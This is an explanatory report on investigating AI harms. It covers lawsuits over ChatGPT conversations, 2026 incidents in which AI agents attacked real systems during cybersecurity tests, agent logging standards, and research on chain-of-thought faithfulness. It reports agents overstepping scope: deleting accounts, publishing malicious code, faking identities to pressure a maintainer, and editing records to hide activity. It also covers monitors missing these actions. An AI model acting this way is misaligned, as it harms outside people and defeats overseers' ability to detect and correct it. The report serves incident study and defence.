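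A ruling on another killer's conversations has since weakened one possible ground for secrecy. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI. The company had banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had then opened another. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI asked a federal court in California to keep her conversations sealed, partly under the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications.

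On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives, which the parties may propose to submit under seal. The decision concerned material already before the court, so it does not establish that a bereaved family can obtain a dead user's conversations before suing. Another company, or OpenAI in another case, could still make a better argument about the Act. But the decision makes a blanket claim of secrecy harder to sustain once conversations are in evidence.

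### Where the cases stand

Neither state case had produced a reported ruling on the cause of death by early December 2026. In February, a judge joined both with ten other suits against OpenAI for shared pretrial management. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred new discovery motions until a coordinating judge took over, although the parties still had to discuss existing disputes. This delayed any court dispute over internal records such as the original safety scores.

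By August the cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination may eventually help the families with evidence, because lawyers can obtain OpenAI's test results and design documents once for everyone and compare how its systems handled different users, though each family will still need to prove what caused its own loss.

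State lawsuits are another way to obtain OpenAI's records. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes October complaints that draw on the company's public safety claims, whistleblowers' accounts and its own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents. This material can show what OpenAI promised and what its staff had warned about, but it cannot replace logs of what the company's systems detected about a particular user.

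The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death. They may also get internal records sooner than the families. In April, before suing, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that his office would subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University.

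## AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026: how developers and testers investigated

Nobody died when AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026. The investigations that followed are among the fullest published accounts of harm by AI agents, because the investigators had the agents' transcripts and could still run the models. They could restart an agent partway through its task, change something it had read, and see whether it still attacked. This was possible because an agent working alone gets most of its input from computers, whose responses another program can imitate. A replay of Adam Raine's conversations, by contrast, could not show what he would have written after a different reply.

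The agents were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Developers and government testers use these exercises to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. They switch off the filters that normally block requests to carry out cyberattacks so that they can see the model's full ability.

### Anthropic's four incidents

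On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it published a much longer assessment that added a fourth. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent could attack.

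| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The run reached its limit on text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
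| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software in a public repository and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

The entry for Opus 4.7 describes the most aggressive of its four runs, each of which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even with complete transcripts, Anthropic initially misstated how long the malicious software had stayed online and how many systems the internal model had entered. It corrected both errors on 10 September.

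### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its August 2026 *Incident Report*, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
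|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edits might have misled investigators who had only the public pages, but the transcript recorded both the original activity and the edits. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

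The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rate of 9 in 43 may therefore overstate how often the behaviour would begin without outside prompting. Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs have a similar problem, because the agent found accounts in the company's system that other AI agents had probably created.

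### How long the incidents went unnoticed

No alarm alerted Anthropic to its incidents. It found the first three by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch that staff found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch included the Opus 4.6 run from January, so that incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The public repository, by contrast, removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour.

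Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check on the method, but the search could have missed others if it shared a similar weakness to one of Anthropic's existing monitors. That monitor, also based on a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

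The unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered them within about three days. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have escaped notice for longer.

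Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of these cases, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored" (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*).

### How Anthropic judged what its models believed

In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

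The investigators read the models' written reasoning, paused transcripts to ask the models questions, examined the models' internal activity, and reran the models from chosen points with edited transcripts. The internal activity gave only weak evidence.

Investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison slightly favours the copies, because the investigators asked them directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original agent had to raise the question itself. But the agent described the results as part of the simulation in 72 percent of cases, so inattention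 explains only part of the gap.

The investigators also paused the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the software, the rate was close to zero. The rate later rose to about 40 percent after the scaffold condensed the transcript into a summary for the second time. Condensing a transcript adds no new evidence, so the agent's answers must have depended partly on how much of its earlier work it could see.

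These answers are hard to interpret as beliefs, because the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when investigators told it that its answer was a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### What changed when Anthropic edited the transcripts

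Reruns with edited transcripts test cause more directly. The figures below come from Anthropic, which used another Claude model to simulate the outside systems in reruns that lasted several steps.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88 percent of reruns instead of 11, but took out-of-scope actions in about 45 percent either way |
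| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 percent of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40 percent if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It continued to access the company's site in 67 percent of reruns instead of 69 |
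| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It continued in 23 percent instead of 69, mostly without changing anything |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It stopped in no reruns, instead of 5.5 percent |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit its written reasoning, in which it had already called the target real. The model assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the name nearly matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Under the but-for test, the missing information about permission was therefore a cause of the attack, but the missing information about whether the company was real was not.

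The internal model stopped after recognising a real company, which appeared responsible, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point. It might have stopped later in other reruns, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was. Investigators cannot tell from a single transcript how likely an agent was to act as it did.

### How AISI replayed the attack on the software project

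*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own experiments. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The investigators created such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and replaced misleading terms in it, for example changing "personas" to "people".

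They then added as many as 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran Mythos 5 from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A program without internet access simulated the replies from outside systems.

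Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays when the summary contained all 16 clarifications, as it did with none. AISI defined continuing broadly, to include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. But once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

AISI then added a section telling the agent not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done. This reduced attacks to 3 in 25. An explicit prohibition was therefore far more effective than giving the model facts from which it could have inferred that it should stop.

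AISI changed several facts at once, so the experiment is less precise than a replay with a single change. This matters little for the main result, since even changing all 16 together did not lower the attack rate. A more serious problem is that the edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, which gave the agent conflicting guidance. The agent might have attacked less often if the summary had left those steps out.

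This may also explain why telling Mythos 5 outright that a system was real stopped it from using its original route in Anthropic's reruns, but similar statements did not stop it in AISI's. Anthropic put its statement in the latest message the model read, while AISI's clarifications were spread through long notes about an attack already under way. Anthropic's reminders also worked less well when they came a few turns earlier. But the exercises differed in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

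AISI also studied how Mythos 5 justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators listed 15 types of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent continue.

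In the record of the original run, a summary of the agent's reasoning contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusal came from the separate model that writes these summaries. An investigator unaware of the separate model could have thought that Mythos 5 had objected to the task.

### Where the developer and the tester agree

In the AISI incident, Anthropic was responsible for the model and AISI for the test, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part. In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. But it later criticised its own model harshly in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines one transcript in depth and the other eight more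 briefly. The assessment calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI had already acknowledged in August that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In its October investigation, AISI found what it calls "motivated reasoning", which closely matches the biased reasoning Anthropic had described in September. The agreement is reassuring, but the findings are not fully independent, because the two organisations discussed them as they worked and published on the same day. Both also arranged for METR to review their transcripts.

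XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that AISI and Anthropic differ over why newer Claude models behave better. Both built simulated tests based on the incidents. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios several times and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

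| Model | AISI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because its definition was broader and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst of these models in both tests, and its successors did much better. But the tests' results differ sharply on how much risk remains, so neither set of figures is a good estimate of how often an agent would attack in ordinary use.

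Anthropic attributes the improvement largely to training, and has evidence that no outside tester could produce. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimate blocked its task. Anthropic released the other, which its employees found more usable, and now says that removing those exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

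AISI is more cautious because the newer models often wrote that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse when it does not recognise one, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The training experiment does not settle this because it also measured behaviour in simulated tests.

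### Causes in the model and in the set-up

Both the models and the set-ups were causes under the but-for test. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI's incident also required internet access, which AISI had allowed so that agents could download tools. But AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. The software developer Simon Willison found the lack of any network restrictions the most surprising part of AISI's report.

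Disabling the safeguards was also a cause, but a less informative one. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The instructions for the exercise would themselves have triggered the filters, so leaving them on would have prevented the test as well as the attacks.

Other faults in the set-ups made the agents more likely to look for targets elsewhere. The internal model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran the transcript with instructions that allowed the model to give up if its environment failed, the model always gave up within four turns of losing the target. The early Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. In some of AISI's runs,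 a faulty prompt left the agent with no apparent solution within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The best evidence that the model itself was a cause comes from the other models AISI tested under the same conditions. Five of them took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have contained such actions. However, some of the five may have been unable to attack rather than unwilling. In AISI's later scenarios, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, not because they judged an attack to be harmful or out of scope. Better containment would have prevented these incidents whatever the models' tendencies, but it would not have changed how the models behave when their work requires internet access.

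### Meta's and Google's incidents

Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a company post from August about an outside firm's test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. They also cite an NBC News report from September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three systems. Martin told Scientific American that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, had been connected to the internet by accident.

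The AISI paper cites no replay experiments or independent investigation for Meta or Google. For a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it cites a technical report from OpenAI and a brief investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Without comparable evidence from Meta and Google, outsiders can learn that a test reached real systems but not whether the model would have stopped if it had known its target was real.

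## What an AI agent's log should contain

Anthropic and AISI could investigate their agents' attacks closely because they had complete transcripts. An organisation that uses an agent in its ordinary work has to decide what to save before it knows what will go wrong.

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies save the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent by default, including the model, the scaffold's filters, and any second model that checks the first one's answers. Each entry would also include the time, the location, the component's name, and anonymised codes for the user and the session. Proposals and draft technical standards from 2026 add detail about permissions, approvals and tampering.

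### An invented case: the wrong strength of morphine

Suppose a hospital stocks morphine in ampoules of 1 milligram per millilitre, and an AI agent reorders drugs when supplies run low. One day it orders ampoules of 10 milligrams per millilitre, and a pharmacist approves the order on a phone. Three weeks later, a nurse who expects the usual ampoules gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The nurse's failure to read the label is one cause, but investigators also need to know why the stronger ampoules were on the ward.

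The table lists ten fields for the agent's log. For each one, the last column gives a question that investigators could not answer from the log without it.

| Field | What to save | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time of every entry, from a synchronised clock | Had the wholesaler already corrected its catalogue when the agent read it? |
| Identity | The agent, and the person or department it acted for | Which of the hospital's agents placed the order, and for whom? |
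| Versions | Model, scaffold, tools and settings | Did the mistakes begin with last week's update? |
| System instructions | The full standing instructions in force | Had the hospital told the agent to accept another strength when the usual one ran out? |
| Context | Everything the model received at each step | Did the model receive the strength, or had the scaffold cut it from the product description? |
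| Tool calls and results | The exact request and the exact reply | Did the wholesaler receive the strength that the model had chosen? |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do, and who had allowed it | Had someone removed a rule that limited orders to approved strengths? |
| Human approval | Who approved what, when, and an image of the screen | Did the pharmacist's screen show the strength? |
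| Messages between agents | Full text, sender and recipient | Did the agent that counts ward stock request the wrong strength, or did its message change on the way? |
| Safety alerts | Each alert, its threshold and the response | Did a warning appear, and who dismissed it? |

Some of these fields overlap, which helps investigators locate faults. The context contains what the model received and wrote, while the tool log contains what the scaffold sent to the wholesaler. If the model wrote 1 milligram and the scaffold sent 10, the fault is in the scaffold.

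Engineers can also use the versions, instructions and context to replay a run. Ezell and colleagues propose saving the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Engineers could then rerun the agent from the step before the order, with the strength added to the product description, to test whether the missing strength was a cause.

### Details that a log can miss

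A log can record every action an agent took and still omit the state of the tool it used. Ezell and colleagues want companies to save details such as the contents of a shopping basket before, during and after an agent uses it. If someone had left the strong ampoules in the hospital's basket the day before, the agent might only have confirmed an order that was already wrong. They also want companies to record how the agent gained access to a tool. It may have used a password from its user or developer, or created its own account, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI incident.

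Long-running agents write notes to themselves, and a false note can cause harm much later. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists changes to an agent's memory among the events to log, along with rejected requests, access to passwords and the installation of new skills. If the agent had noted in January that the ward now used 10-milligram ampoules, a log that started in March would show the order but not the note that led to it.

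The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Its minimum log has seven items:

- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
- the tool or resource it uses
- the action it requests and whether the system allows it
- the time, with a code that links related entries
- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
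- any later withdrawal of permission, with the reason

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum includes the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The hospital could therefore meet it with an entry that reads "place order, permitted" and omits the strength.

Approvals need the same details. In a case Zhao invented, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a file to a press address after someone confirms the action in the agent's chat window. The agent's software records the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has none for that email. The IETF draft accepts such a confirmation only if software ties it to a permission from the server. The firm's policy in Zhao's example also requires the permission to name the recipient and the exact attachment.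 The hospital could require a permission to name the drug, strength and quantity.

Even a detailed permission doesn't show what the person understood, as Zhao acknowledges. An image of the screen gives investigators better evidence of that. If the pharmacist's phone showed only "morphine ampoules, 40 boxes", the pharmacist had no chance to notice the error. If it showed the strength clearly, investigators would ask how many orders the pharmacist had to approve that day and how long the screen was open.

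Messages between agents are harder to collect because the agents may belong to different companies. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part and include a shared code so an auditor can join the records. In one example, a purchasing agent runs for days or weeks while its permissions change. The log would list each change in order, so an auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

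Someone also has to make sure the records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. That works for the hospital's own two agents, but it is less clear who would do it if the purchasing agent negotiated with an agent run by the wholesaler.

### How much space the text needs

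A text log takes little space if it saves only what is new at each step. Models process text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, the log will hold 400,000 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes.

If the scaffold saved the whole context at every step, it would save the first 2,000 tokens 200 times, the next 2,000 tokens 199 times, and so on, for a total of 40.2 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a million such runs would cost about $3,200 a month, compared with about $32 if the scaffold saved only the tokens added at each step.

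Storing additions to the context is enough only if investigators can rebuild the full context exactly. Scaffolds often replace earlier text with a summary, as AISI's did, so the log has to include each summary and identify the text it replaced. The scaffold can also save a hash of the full context at each step, which works like the checksum of Tesla's snapshot. If the rebuilt context gives the same hash, investigators have the right text. 200 hashes of 32 bytes each add only 6.4 kilobytes.

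Images take far more space. A browser agent that saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at every step would add 100 megabytes to its log over 200 steps. Recording the model's internal activity would take even more space.

### What a hash chain proves

A company could edit its log before investigators see it, but a hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software calculates a hash of the first entry and stores it in the second. It then hashes the second entry, including the stored hash, and puts the result in the third. If someone later changes a drug's strength in entry 50 from 10 milligrams to 1, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the stored hash in every later entry.

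Anyone who controls the whole log can do this quickly, so the hospital also needs to give recent hashes to an outsider, such as an auditor, who does not need to see the entries. If the hospital sends its latest hash every hour, nobody can alter an older entry without contradicting a hash the auditor already has.

The hash chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the hash, not that they were true or complete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a programming agent, by making its scaffold omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the software had calculated the hashes from the falsified entries.

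Logs can also lose information without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, as released. It rejects some of the model's replies, including those that contain several tool calls, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models they tested, this happened in 19 of 28 runs. Across 365 unaltered logs from five agents, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

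Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues made a single change to each log, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes, and panels of three people noticed 37 percent by majority vote. The same logs were still useful for finding faults, which the AI readers named correctly in 74 to 91 percent of runs.

### A second record from someone else

Comparing an agent's log with an independent record reveals alterations much better than reading only the log. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of the messages that passed between the scaffold and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

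The researchers controlled the test environment, so their separate log was reliable. A hospital that let the same team run both logs would gain less protection. The model's provider could keep the second record, and in this experiment its stored copies matched the researchers' log byte for byte. The wholesaler's order records could confirm what the agent ordered, just as Volvo's modules in Tempe confirmed how Uber's car had moved. Neither the provider's copies nor the wholesaler's records would show what the pharmacist saw.

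The amount of independent evidence the hospital needs depends on the claim. Zhao shows that one clear case of an unapproved order can disprove the claim that a pharmacist approves every order, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the hospital needs independent evidence that it has found every order, because the agent's log might omit the one that nobody approved.

Few agents come with such a record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a log outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model judged the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 and rated the other as partly meeting this standard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* says that most agents use a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. At a minimum, the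 agent and its tools should not be able to edit or delete past entries.

### Why agents' logs need to last longer

Car recorders save space with a rolling buffer, a memory that holds the last few seconds of data and overwrites anything older. The recorder keeps the buffer's contents only when something triggers it, such as an airbag deploying. If the buffer is too short, as Ford's two-second buffer was in Philadelphia, the recorder has already overwritten the important data by then.

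A crash is an obvious trigger, but an agent's harmful action may look ordinary at the time. In the hospital case, the overdose happened 21 days after the order. If staff took another two weeks to trace the ampoules to the agent, they would look for the log on day 35, five days after a system with a 30-day limit had deleted it. Real delays can be much longer. One of Anthropic's agent attacks went unnoticed for about seven months.

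A 30-day limit on storing logs is realistic. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period, but would extend it when an incident needs investigation and set a longer one from the start for riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

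Triggers are more useful for extending storage than for starting it. The hospital could suspend deletion after an injury report, a returned delivery, a dismissed alert or a lawyer's letter. It could delete screenshots after 30 days unless one of these occurred, and keep the much smaller text for longer. How long to keep a log depends on how long the action it records can still cause harm. An ampoule might sit in a cupboard for eight months, so the hospital should keep the log of a drug order at least until the drug expires. The suspension also has to cover every copy, since Tesla's car marked its own snapshot for deletion within minutes of sending it.

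### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems, whose providers must design them to comply | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life |
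| 19 | Providers, which develop or sell the system | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, which use the system | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

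According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, logs must cover events that help companies identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition searches. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Such a log could have shown Fargo's detectives which images West Fargo had searched. But the article does not require similarity scores or the other candidate matches, which defence lawyers in New Jersey wanted.

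The retention rules, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces for providers, also leave gaps. Companies must keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, but data protection law can require a shorter period. The duty covers only logs the company controls, and a hospital may control only some of an agent's logs if another company hosts it.

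The purchasing agent might not count as high-risk. Under the preamble to the 2026 regulation, a system intended solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency does not serve a safety function. A hospital could argue that reordering stock is such a purpose, even though a wrong order can injure a patient.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers should monitor. EN 18229-1 refers to a second draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for help with logging. Neither was final in September 2026, according to Zhao. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows an officially published standard, so these documents will strongly influence what companies record. By October, the only standard published under the Act concerned quality management,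 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

### Objections to complete logs

Complete logs can expose people's private lives. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case, though most of the users had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September. A rule that requires longer storage creates the same risk, because a court can order a company to preserve or disclose whatever it has.

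Companies can limit this exposure without discarding the evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions when a case justifies it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting selected fields and restricting access to stated purposes. The hospital could let managers see a redacted log and encrypt the complete one with a key split between the hospital and an independent body, so that neither could open it alone. Destroying the key at the end of the retention period would make every encrypted copy unreadable.

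The hospital could redact its logs by replacing patients' names with codes and still answer every question in the table. Redaction works less well for a chatbot's logs. In Adam Raine's case, the private conversation was the evidence, so restricting access to it would protect his privacy better than removing text.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. Investigators could then check whether a document they already had was the one the agent used, but they could not recover a missing document, so hashes can't replace the context. Hashes also hide short values badly. Morphine, for example, comes in only a few strengths, so anyone could hash each one and look for a match.

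Companies also worry about trade secrets, since logs can reveal their instructions to the model and how the scaffold works. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators examine sensitive material on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. Courts already use similar limits for source code.

Logs also pose a security risk because they may contain passwords or access tokens, the digital keys that let an agent use a service. The IETF draft recommends recording a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. A second record gives thieves another target, so Zhao would limit it to the fields needed for the comparison. Storing text costs little, as the arithmetic shows, but images and staff time add to the expense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links between related records as the most expensive part to store and search.

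Legal exposure may be the strongest reason for companies to keep less data. A detailed log can become evidence against the company that kept it, while a company that deletes its logs early can often say that nobody knows what happened. Logs can also help a defendant, as Tesla's lawyer argued about the recovered snapshot, and the hospital's log might show that the wholesaler had sent the wrong ampoules. But a company cannot know in advance which side a log will help. A legal minimum would reduce the advantage of deleting early for the systems it covers. Contracts that allow no storage would still leave investigators without a log, so Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on which customers can have such contracts.

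## What a model's reasoning and internal states can show after an incident

A complete log of an agent's run still leaves out what the model computed between reading its input and writing its output. Uber's test car stored that middle step in a readable form because its designers had defined labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". In a language model, each layer produces thousands of numbers for each token, called activations, whose meanings emerge during training instead of being defined by designers. An investigator who examined the activations from an agent's attack on a real company would therefore find no entry labeled "real company".

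Investigators therefore need substitutes. They can read the reasoning the model wrote, run the model again, or try to decode its activations, which is the aim of interpretability research.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information from the prompt should affect the answer through the written reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, the information can also affect the answer directly, so the written reasoning may look convincing even though the answer did not depend on it.

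In the usual test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a version in which they ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added line where the user suggests an answer but claims to be unsure. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint is a cause of the switch under the but-for test. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

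In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

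Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 percent of those given with a hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged a suggestion from the user only 53.9 percent of the time.

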